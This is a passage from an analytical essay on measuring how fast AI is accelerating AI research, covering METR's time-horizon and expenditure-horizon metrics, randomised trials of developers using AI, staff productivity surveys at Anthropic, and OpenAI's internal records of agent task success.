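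The latest estimates are much less certain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, or about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. For Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

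The ceiling exists because the set has too few tasks that the models still fail. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, counts 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks in the full set that METR put at eight hours or more, it had timed people on only 5, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

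More long tasks would narrow the range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design.

METR extended its tests in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The update raises the upper limit of the tests, but the lengths of the new tasks are again estimates, so it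 is still uncertain how long such tasks really take.

Others have tried to estimate time horizons above the ceiling indirectly. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores to estimate that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This assumes that the index and the time horizon will keep rising together as they did for earlier models, which nobody can check without longer test tasks.

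### Clean tasks and messy work

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unlike real work. Much of this argument comes from METR's own paper. A program scores every task, so the goal has to be precise. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and is rarely penalised for a mistake.

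METR tried to measure how much these differences matter by rating its longer tasks for messiness. It checked each task for 16 features common in real work, such as scarce resources, irreversible mistakes, and an environment that changes while the agent works, and gave one point for each. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

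Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones that took people equally long. But their scores on both had been rising at a similar rate, which METR takes as evidence that the trend does not depend on tidy tasks. The messiness ratings therefore support METR's claims about how fast models are improving better than its claims about how capable they are. METR also had no tasks in the range of messiness it assigned to a research paper, so the comparison does not cover research.

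Code can pass every automated test and still be unusable. In March 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of several software projects reviewed code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. A time horizon based on what maintainers would accept would be shorter, though the agents might do better if they were told what was wrong and could try again.

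The November update includes tests of some of the missing work. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's own researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised claims about AI progress, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was unsurprised by the results. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, so this failure is more relevant to research automation than another doubling on software tasks would be. But the test covered only one kind of design work, and the staff of one organisation judged the results.

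Companies have begun to publish success rates on their researchers' real tasks, and these suggest much shorter horizons than METR's measure does. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes, whereas METR's trend would predict tasks 33 times as long. Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam cites an estimate that someone who knows the field well could be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave at least a threefold gap, which the messiness of real tasks could plausibly explain.

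Witkin's conclusion is still too strong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would each take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured time horizons would have suggested. Both projects had very precise specifications. The time horizon therefore seems to be a fair guide to precisely specified work, and may even understate what agents can do, but it seems less useful for work where somebody first has to decide what the goal should be.

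### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Witkin also objects that METR's human testers were a very small and biased sample, drawn from people its staff knew. METR describes the people it hires as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most from leading universities. It accepts that they probably take longer than somebody doing the same work in a familiar job, which makes the horizons too long. Leaving out failed attempts makes the horizons too short, because if only the quickest people finish a hard task, the task looks shorter than it is.

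Errors in the recorded times matter little for the trend if they are off by the same factor for every task. If every task really took a tenth of the recorded time, the doubling time would not change, but models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later than the chart suggests. That delay is nearly two years at the original pace and about 14 months at the pace since 2023.

Errors that vary with task length are more serious. When METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled in less than three months instead of seven. METR suspects this was partly because the people who estimated the task times left out the time a programmer needs to get to know the code, which makes up much of a short task but little of a long one. This made the short tasks look even shorter relative to the long ones, so the set seemed to cover a wider range of difficulty and the same improvement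 in the models counted as more doublings.

Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but has a more basic objection, that the time a person needs is the wrong measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Language models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", which takes a person a few seconds to count, yet they could write an essay in moments that would take a person all afternoon.

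On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people partly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, and compared this with the human time. The two rose together overall, but difficulty for AI hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier to achieve than progress from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If the length of task that models could complete doubled quickly within that range, it would be little evidence of how fast they were improving.

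The relationship between human time and model success is weaker in other fields. METR left some benchmarks out of its main analysis of these fields because human time was too weakly related to success for a horizon to be meaningful. In the fields it kept, horizons grew at broadly similar rates from very different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's horizon for software is no guide to its horizon for planning experiments, for example.

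Marcus and Witkin also criticise the 50% success rate. Few employers would keep an assistant who failed half the time. METR correctly answers that the 80% horizon has grown at much the same rate, but the two horizons aren't interchangeable. The 80% horizon is the better guide to what a model can do reliably, and for Opus 4.6 it is about an hour's work, compared with a day and a half's at 50%.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

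A month has become a common milestone in forecasts, including the one behind AI 2027. In 2025, METR projected that models could carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade. Newer figures suggest they would get there between January and June 2027, if horizons keep doubling at the rates measured since 2023 and 2024. This assumes a working month of about 170 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the top of its range, the dates would be 7 to 11 months earlier, and if it is at the bottom, 4 to 5 months later.

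A model with a month-long horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks. If its success rate fell with task length as gradually as that of Opus 4.6, it would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 hours. If an experienced employee works ten times as fast as METR's testers, a task that takes a tester a month would take the employee about two days.

A researcher's month also has a different structure from a month-long task. METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system can be a long task because each repair exposes the next fault. The team studying near-duplicate documents might spend a month on many short pieces of work, such as writing a filter, making a few charts, holding two meetings and arguing about whether a result is noise. An AI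 with a horizon of a few hours might do most of this work, but even one with a month-long horizon might be unable to determine whether the result is noise.

A time horizon can also understate how much work AI could do. It describes how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. A laboratory could also run many agents at once. In a month, a thousand agents with a one-day horizon could do far more than a thousand days of routine work, if the work could be split and somebody could check it. But neither speed nor numbers would provide more computers for experiments, so even an extremely long horizon would not be enough to establish that AI can automate research.

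### Measuring a task in dollars

A time horizon also leaves out cost. METR does not fix a budget for the people or the agents, and it records only whether each attempt passed. This may not matter much for ordinary software tasks. Redwood Research calculates that models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as tasks have become longer. That figure covers the cost of running the model, but in AI research the experiments can cost far more.

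METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026) plots how much an agent improves something as its spending rises, and does the same for people. Agents tend to gain quickly and then level off, as they did on RE-Bench, while people make steadier progress. The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which the two curves cross and people become the better buy.

METR explains the shape of these curves by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples cheaply and then finds no more, and a second agent of the same kind would find the same branches bare. A laboratory therefore can't get twice the improvement by paying for the same run twice, and a good result on a small budget is weak evidence of how well an agent will do on a large one.

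METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight GPUs. It chose this problem because people had already worked hard on it and left a record of their progress. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a 33-fold speedup. Muon, a training method invented in the competition, has since become widely used in larger models.

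Nobody had recorded the human effort, so METR estimated it. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement. An AI judge also read the code and discussion behind every record and estimated the hours. Where METR could compare the judge's totals with the contributors' recollections, the judge's were too low, so METR multiplied all of them by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

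The true figure could easily be twice METR's estimate. METR did not count the approximately 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas for 18 records. That is about 28 hours per record, more than the average of 24 that the two contributors reported for the work itself. The estimate also leaves out most of the research elsewhere that inspired some of the records.

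The cost of the human work behind each 1% improvement did not rise as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, even though ideas normally get harder to find. Contributors said good ideas were becoming scarcer, but they had also become better at looking for them. METR doubts that these two effects would balance over a wider range of training times. The early records cost much less, around $200 for each 1%, because contributors were mostly borrowing known techniques.

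### How six models did on the speedrun

METR gave six models up to $10,000 and up to five days each to improve on a record from March 2026. The money had to cover both model fees and experiments. METR used a recent record because, when it tried one from 2024, the models appeared to remember improvements people had made later.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains had turned out to be noise, had expenditure horizons of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest and GPT-5.5 second at $2,300. After spending $3,300, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.3% faster, which METR thinks is the speedup $3,300 of human labour would have bought. By the end of its run, the speedup was about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% speedup.

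These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumption changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and the highest figure exceeds the largest budget METR tested. METR measured the size of the agents' improvement much more reliably, because it reran their solutions at least 40 times. Under every assumption, agents working alone contributed little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the competition.

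The competition's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting. Counting only those changes would lower the horizons to at most about $2,000 and $1,200. He admired how GPT-5.5 had reorganised data loading but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, most of them small adjustments to the same few settings. Such adjustments seldom help with other models, whereas human contributors more often changed the model's design.

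Computing for experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs, so counting only the models' fees would have made the agents look three to ten times cheaper. The human contributors each used only $3,000–4,000 of computing across all their records, and one said that they were short of ideas, not compute. The agents had 32 GPUs available throughout, and METR thinks its set-up encouraged them to run wasteful experiments. A more economical set-up would lower the agents' costs, but METR doubts that it would lead to a much larger speedup, because their progress had nearly levelled off.

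This measure is closer than a time horizon to the decision a company faces, which is whether to spend its next dollar on people, agents or computers. It still works only where progress is a single number that is easy to check. It also scores people and agents separately. METR would like to add a third curve for people working with agents, which should lie above both, but nobody has run the experiment needed to draw it. The speedrun's results therefore show that agents could not replace its contributors, but not how much faster the contributors could work with agents' help.

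The results also predate GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted at the time that the newest generation of models could change the results. Mythos 5.1 did well on the low-budget version, which probably means that its curve starts more steeply. But agents already compared well with people on small budgets, so this result does not show how soon the curve levels off.

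If a future agent kept making improvements at least as cheaply as people at every budget, the curves would never cross and the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR would then report its progress as it does a person's, in dollars per 1% improvement. An agent that did this only on the speedrun would have automated one unusually measurable piece of research. METR suggests that if agents did this throughout a leading laboratory's work, AI research would count as automated under many of the definitions in companies' safety policies.

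## Randomised trials and surveys of people working with AI

METR's cost curves treat people and agents as alternatives, but most researchers at AI companies now work with agents. To find out how much faster or more productive AI makes them, an evaluator can compare their work with and without it, or ask them. A randomised trial makes the comparison fair by assigning AI to people or tasks at random. Surveys are far cheaper, and most of the uplift figures that AI companies publish come from them. When METR ran a trial in 2025 and also asked the participants how much AI had helped, their answers were badly wrong.

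### The 2025 trial of open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which had 16 participants and used the AI tools of February to June 2025. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. One developer, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

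Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on 136 tasks, and no generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour and had them record their screens. They reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for afterwards.

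Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Outside experts who did not yet know the result were further off. On average, 34 economists predicted a saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

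The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They could tell a long task from a short one, but they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and were still wrong after weeks of experience.

The participants thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI, but their actual uplift was 0.84, so their reports were too high by a factor of about 1.5. This shows that experienced people can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. But a trial of 16 people using early tools can't show that the error stays the same as AI improves, so dividing every later self-report by 1.5 wouldn't reliably correct it.

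The developers defined their tasks before randomisation, so AI could not appear useful merely by making code longer or by leading people to split one job into several. Earlier field studies lacked this protection because they counted lines of code or completed changes. Becker and colleagues found that developers in their own trial wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a large gain in productivity even though the developers got slower.

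### Why AI slowed them down

To look for causes, METR's researchers labelled what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours for analysis. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions to the AI, waiting for it, checking its output, and doing nothing visible on the screen.

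Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it did not help. They knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to add. The projects were large and complicated. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked the unwritten knowledge that contributors gain over years. The researchers warn against relying on any one of these findings, since the trial was too small to test them separately.

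One participant gives a more ordinary reason in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He would look at social media while the AI was working and stay there long after it had finished, though he says he was more careful about this during the trial. His measured effect ranged from a 200% slowdown to a 40% speedup, so the trial could not establish whether AI had helped him. Each participant did so few tasks that individual results are nearly meaningless, and only the average is very informative.

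The result also depends on the setting. In earlier trials that Becker and colleagues review, AI made people 21% and 56% faster at set programming exercises. Those exercises were self-contained, and one was to write a very simple web server, a program with many examples in the AI's training data. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Research involves that kind of work as well as the kind in their trial. The filter that removes near-duplicate documents might be a short new program, but adding it to the code that trains a company's largest models would be much more like the developers' tasks.

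### The follow-up and the tasks it never saw

The finding applied to early 2025, and coding agents improved a great deal in the following months. METR (2026) therefore began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects.

| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
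|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| The ten who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

For the ten who returned, AI seems to have gone from slowing them down to speeding them up. But both newer intervals include zero effect, and METR does not trust the estimates. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

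A trial can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. With AI, the ten tasks take 7.6 hours, a saving of 24%. If the developer withholds the two tasks with the 80% saving, even a perfectly run trial of the remaining eight will measure a saving of only 10%.

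Other faults in the data were harder to correct. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some let an agent work on one task while they did another, then struggled to say how long the first had taken. Some said that the quality of their work, or how much testing and documentation they did, depended on whether they could use AI, so the recorded times were not always for comparable work. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the rules, although METR thinks the main reason was higher expectations of AI.

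METR judges that the true speedup was probably larger than its figures, and that the developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the acceleration material but the method unreliable. These assessments are compatible because the direction of the main bias is fairly clear, although its size is unknown.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalysed the data to gauge the size of this selection effect. The speedup was about 6% over the whole sample. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Giving more weight to the tasks and people with large gains raised the estimate to about 20%, still much less than the twofold gains common in surveys at the time. But reweighting can't recover results for tasks that nobody submitted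 or developers who didn't take part.

### How the wording changes the answer

Surveys avoid this problem because they do not require anyone to give up AI, but they have other problems. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked four questions about AI's effect. One was about speed, or how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the other three were about the value of the work.

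The median answer on speed was 3, while the medians on value ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected speed to be higher than value, because people with AI take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose somebody spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work that AI doesn't affect, and four hours using AI to build a small website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 156 hours, so this person can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if hardly anyone needed the website, the week was worth little more than it would have been without AI.

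The answers to the three questions about value were only loosely consistent. One question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The second number should normally be larger, because several people have to coordinate and one faster person does not, but METR found no clear difference. A third question asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. This is nearly the inverse of the first question, yet the answers did not match. People seem to have a general sense that AI helps them a lot, which they turn into different numbers depending on the question.

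Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what developers in METR's trial expected at the time, but well above what METR measured. Agreement between two surveys is therefore weak support for either, since respondents in both could be making the same mistake.

The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and those who finish a long questionnaire about AI may have unusual views about it. METR paid about 70% of the participants, $200 each on average. It removed ten people whose responses showed several signs of poor quality, such as contradictory answers.

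METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their estimates to be more accurate. It is equally possible that they overcorrected, or that AI helps less with the work they do.

Seven people answered ten or more to at least two of the value questions, and METR looked at these cases closely. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because they described agents doing things that METR did not think agents could do. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this had increased the quantity of work more than its value. It could not judge the other two. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often people exaggerate, but very high self-reports seem to deserve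 the most suspicion.

METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep AI for a month. The median was 29%, which looks roughly consistent with a large gain. But some respondents named more than their whole salary, and METR had to guess at salaries with the help of an AI model. Employers are also the ones who mainly benefit when staff produce more, so an employee could produce much more with AI and still see no reason to pay for it.

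### Self-reports at Anthropic

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about each of its main recent models. The gains they report have grown very quickly.

| Model | How Anthropic asked | Reported productivity compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Survey of fewer than 20 staff | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 staff | Median 2 times, mean 2.5, range 1.3 to 8 |
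| Claude Mythos Preview | Slack poll of 130 staff | About 4 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Staff self-reports | About 6 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Informal Slack polls | About 12 times on average |

The first row comes from a system card that the LessWrong user wunan discusses. The respondents were heavy AI users. The last two rows come from METR's autumn investigation, as The Indian Express reported. Slack is the messaging service that the company's staff use.

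The samples and methods differ so much that the table is a poor guide to how fast uplift has grown. One answer can also change the result of a smaller survey a good deal. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a mean gain of 152% among 16 people, with a highest answer of 700%. Leaving out one answer of 700% lowers the mean gain to about 115%, which reduces the uplift from 2.5 times to a little over 2 times.

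METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents have been answering the question about speed. Redwood Research found the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview ambiguous and thought that well-informed employees, after careful thought, would put the speedup in their work closer to 1.5 times than to 4 times.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given much lower figures for the company as a whole than staff give for themselves. In February 2026, when the median answer in the Opus 4.6 survey was a doubling, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15–20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. This was a rough guess in conversation, and the two figures describe different things, but the gap gives some idea of how much of the gain in individuals' output can fail to show up in the company's.

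METR was just as cautious about the twelvefold figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because one person's uplift is different from a company's acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a second judgement from the same investigation, that interviews and surveys are consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress but are "challenging to interpret". They would also be consistent with many other conclusions, and METR's case for a doubling rests mainly on other data.

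### A survey used as evidence of safety

The obvious worry about these surveys is that respondents exaggerate what AI can do. Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that a model could not do very much, and the likely error there is that staff understated its abilities.

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests had become too easy to be conclusive, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

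METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in this. The lowest answer the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the results would have looked the same whether all 16 respondents thought the chance was 40% or 1%. That difference matters a great deal for a risk that Anthropic called very low. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

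METR thought the survey's wording could also lead people to understate what the model could do. The survey began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher level of danger, and it put the key question in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. METR also doubted that anyone could judge what a model could do with better tools after using it only briefly.

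Five of the 16 did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then concluded that none of the participants believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, which METR listed as a significant fault in the original report. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But Anthropic checked only the answers that suggested danger, so it would not have found out if anyone had misread the question and chosen the lowest option by mistake.

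METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

METR objects that research could accelerate before full automation, which would be a problem even for a perfect survey. AI might write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction. Staff could then truthfully answer that AI could not replace a researcher, even if AI progress had become much faster.

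### What staff would give up

METR asked people how much of their own salary they would give up. A company could instead ask its researchers how much of their team's resources they would give up to keep their agents. In a hypothetical example, the typical answer might be a third of the team's headcount or a fifth of its computing power.

Taken literally, the answer about headcount would mean that a team of six with agents was about as good as a team of nine without them, making each person with agents worth 1.5 people. The team's output would rise by less than 50%, because larger teams lose time to coordination. The answer about computing would mean that agents helped a team as much as going from 80 computers to 100, an increase of 25%.

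Researchers might find such a question easier to answer than the usual ones. They know what their team does with its computers and colleagues, but few have had to estimate how long last month's work would have taken without AI. Considering a trade would also make them think about the value of the work, since they would be unlikely to give up three of nine colleagues for a website that hardly anyone needed.

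The trade would still be imaginary, so researchers might name a small share because they disliked the idea of giving up their friends, or a large one because they pictured the disruption if the agents disappeared tomorrow. A company could learn more by asking the managers who actually divide its budget between staff, agents and computers. METR similarly recommends asking managers about their employees' gains, because managers are closer to decisions about AI spending.

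### From one person's gain to a company's

Even if everyone's answers were accurate, it would be wrong to treat their average as the company's acceleration. One reason is that the result depends on which type of average is used.

Suppose three people work on a project in turn, and each needs ten days. With AI, two of them become ten times as fast and the third works no faster. The arithmetic mean of their speedups is 7, and the geometric mean, which Anthropic used for its Mythos Preview poll, is about 4.6. But the project goes only 2.5 times as fast, taking 12 days instead of 30, because Amdahl's law applies to people working in sequence as it does to tasks.

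If the same three people handle a steady stream of projects, the company may gain even less at first. The third person still needs ten days for each project, so the team still finishes one every ten days, and half-finished work piles up before the third person's step. If the other two can take over some of the third person's work, the team can finish a project every four days, 2.5 times its old rate. How soon they can do so depends on their skills and on how quickly the company reorganises. A survey of individual productivity would give the same result before and after the reorganisation.

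People also tend to judge a new model by the tasks it has just made easy. Those tasks used to fill much of the week, and the improvement is vivid. A month later they take almost no time, and the week has filled with work that AI does not help with, such as reviewing its output or waiting for experiments. Somebody polled in the first few days is likely to answer with the earlier mix of tasks in mind.

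Individual reports can also leave out gains. If agents do useful research on their own overnight, people may not think to count it as an increase in their own productivity. A survey of individuals also would not easily capture the benefit of a company reorganising its teams around AI. These omissions probably mattered little while people directed nearly all the work, but they will matter more if agents do more of it alone.

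Anthropic has tried to convert the uplift its staff report into the pace of its progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, it wrote that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times as large as the fourfold one it observed, which implies an uplift of around 40-fold. Redwood Research objected that working 40 times faster would far more than double the pace, unless the survey mostly recorded impressions and 40 was just the number staff would give by the time the pace had doubled. In October, when METR estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, staff were reporting an uplift of about 12-fold. Either the conversion set the required uplift too high, or the meaning of the reported numbers had shifted since the spring, or both. A company would need to know which of these happened to use staff reports as a warning sign.

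### What a better trial would look like

A trial could settle much of this if it measured research instead of separate coding tasks. Researchers might give several small teams the same computing budget and the same broad goal, such as making a small language model better at arithmetic within a month, and randomly choose which teams could use AI. Each team would choose its own experiments, so AI could help or mislead it at every stage of the research. Judges who did not know which teams had used AI would then rerun the experiments and measure each team's progress toward the goal.

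This design avoids several faults of METR's follow-up. Nobody could withhold a task, because the organisers would set the goal. How people divided their hours among agents would not affect the measurement, because only the final result would count. The teams could also estimate how much AI had helped them, and the company could compare those estimates with the results to learn how far to trust the same people's answers in its regular surveys.

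METR is considering some of these changes, all of which have drawbacks. Fixed tasks prevent developers from choosing what to submit, but are less like their real work. Assigning AI access by person instead of by task prevents developers from holding back the tasks on which AI helps most. But it gives people who dislike working without AI an even stronger reason not to join, and the trial needs more participants to detect the same effect.

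That last difficulty would be severe for research teams, whose results vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose a typical team's output is above or below the average by a factor of about 1.6. By a standard calculation, a trial would need around ten teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of output, and about 120 to detect a gain of 20%. The larger trial is out of reach. A large company could conceivably run the smaller one, but it would leave the size of the effect very uncertain.

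Willing participants are also getting harder to find, because a trial requires some work to be done without AI. If AI makes a team three times as productive, a month without it loses the team two-thirds of that month's results. The more AI helps, the more a trial sets back both the participants and a company that is racing its competitors. METR's first trial was practical partly because AI was not helping. Higher pay and shorter experiments would persuade some people, but the heaviest users, who are probably of most interest, would lose the most work.

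Those who do agree to work without AI may no longer be a good comparison. One developer in METR's follow-up said that working by hand had come to feel like walking across a city when used to taking an Uber. Someone out of practice may work more slowly without AI than they did before they had it. A trial would then overstate how much AI had added compared with before it was available, though it would correctly measure the effect of the company losing it now. This error and the refusals bias the estimate in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

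A company could reduce the cost by taking away only its newest model and leaving everyone with last year's. Fewer people would refuse, and the trial would measure what the newest model added, which a company often needs to know before releasing a model, though it would not show the total effect of AI.

METR also suggests combining a survey with a small trial. It would ask people how much they would have to be paid to go without AI for a month, then take it away from some of them. Knowing this might happen would give people a reason to think carefully about their answers. If METR also recorded what they produced that month, it could compare the price they named with the output they lost. The heaviest users might name sums that no research budget could cover, but even those answers would be more informative than responses to a Slack poll.

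Some methods don't require anyone to stop using AI. METR used 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to estimate an upper limit on the time the agent saved them. The transcripts at least record what people asked the agent to do, which they may not remember accurately when they answer a survey.

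## Records of how AI is used inside companies

When a researcher gives an agent a task, the company's systems can record the request, the agent's steps and often some evidence of how the work turned out. METR's collection of its own staff's transcripts is a small example, and AI companies now analyse such records on a much larger scale. The records cover real research, and collecting them doesn't require researchers to work without AI or estimate how much it helped. OpenAI published the most detailed figures in two reports, on September 6 and November 18, 2026. Google DeepMind published a smaller set in October.

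### How OpenAI measures its agents' work

For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' work into the six stages of Epoch AI's task list and measured each stage in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. A stage therefore looks large if agents write a lot for it. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August, agents were writing more in every category, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny share of the total.

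Token counts don't measure whether the work succeeded, so OpenAI had an AI agent classify the outcome of each task from the records. The company grouped the tasks by its estimate of how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and dropped any point on its chart that came from fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 people. It also recorded when researchers stepped in to steer the agent doing the task, which they did at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

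In the November report, OpenAI estimates that the rate at which agents succeeded without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied even more between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

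| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
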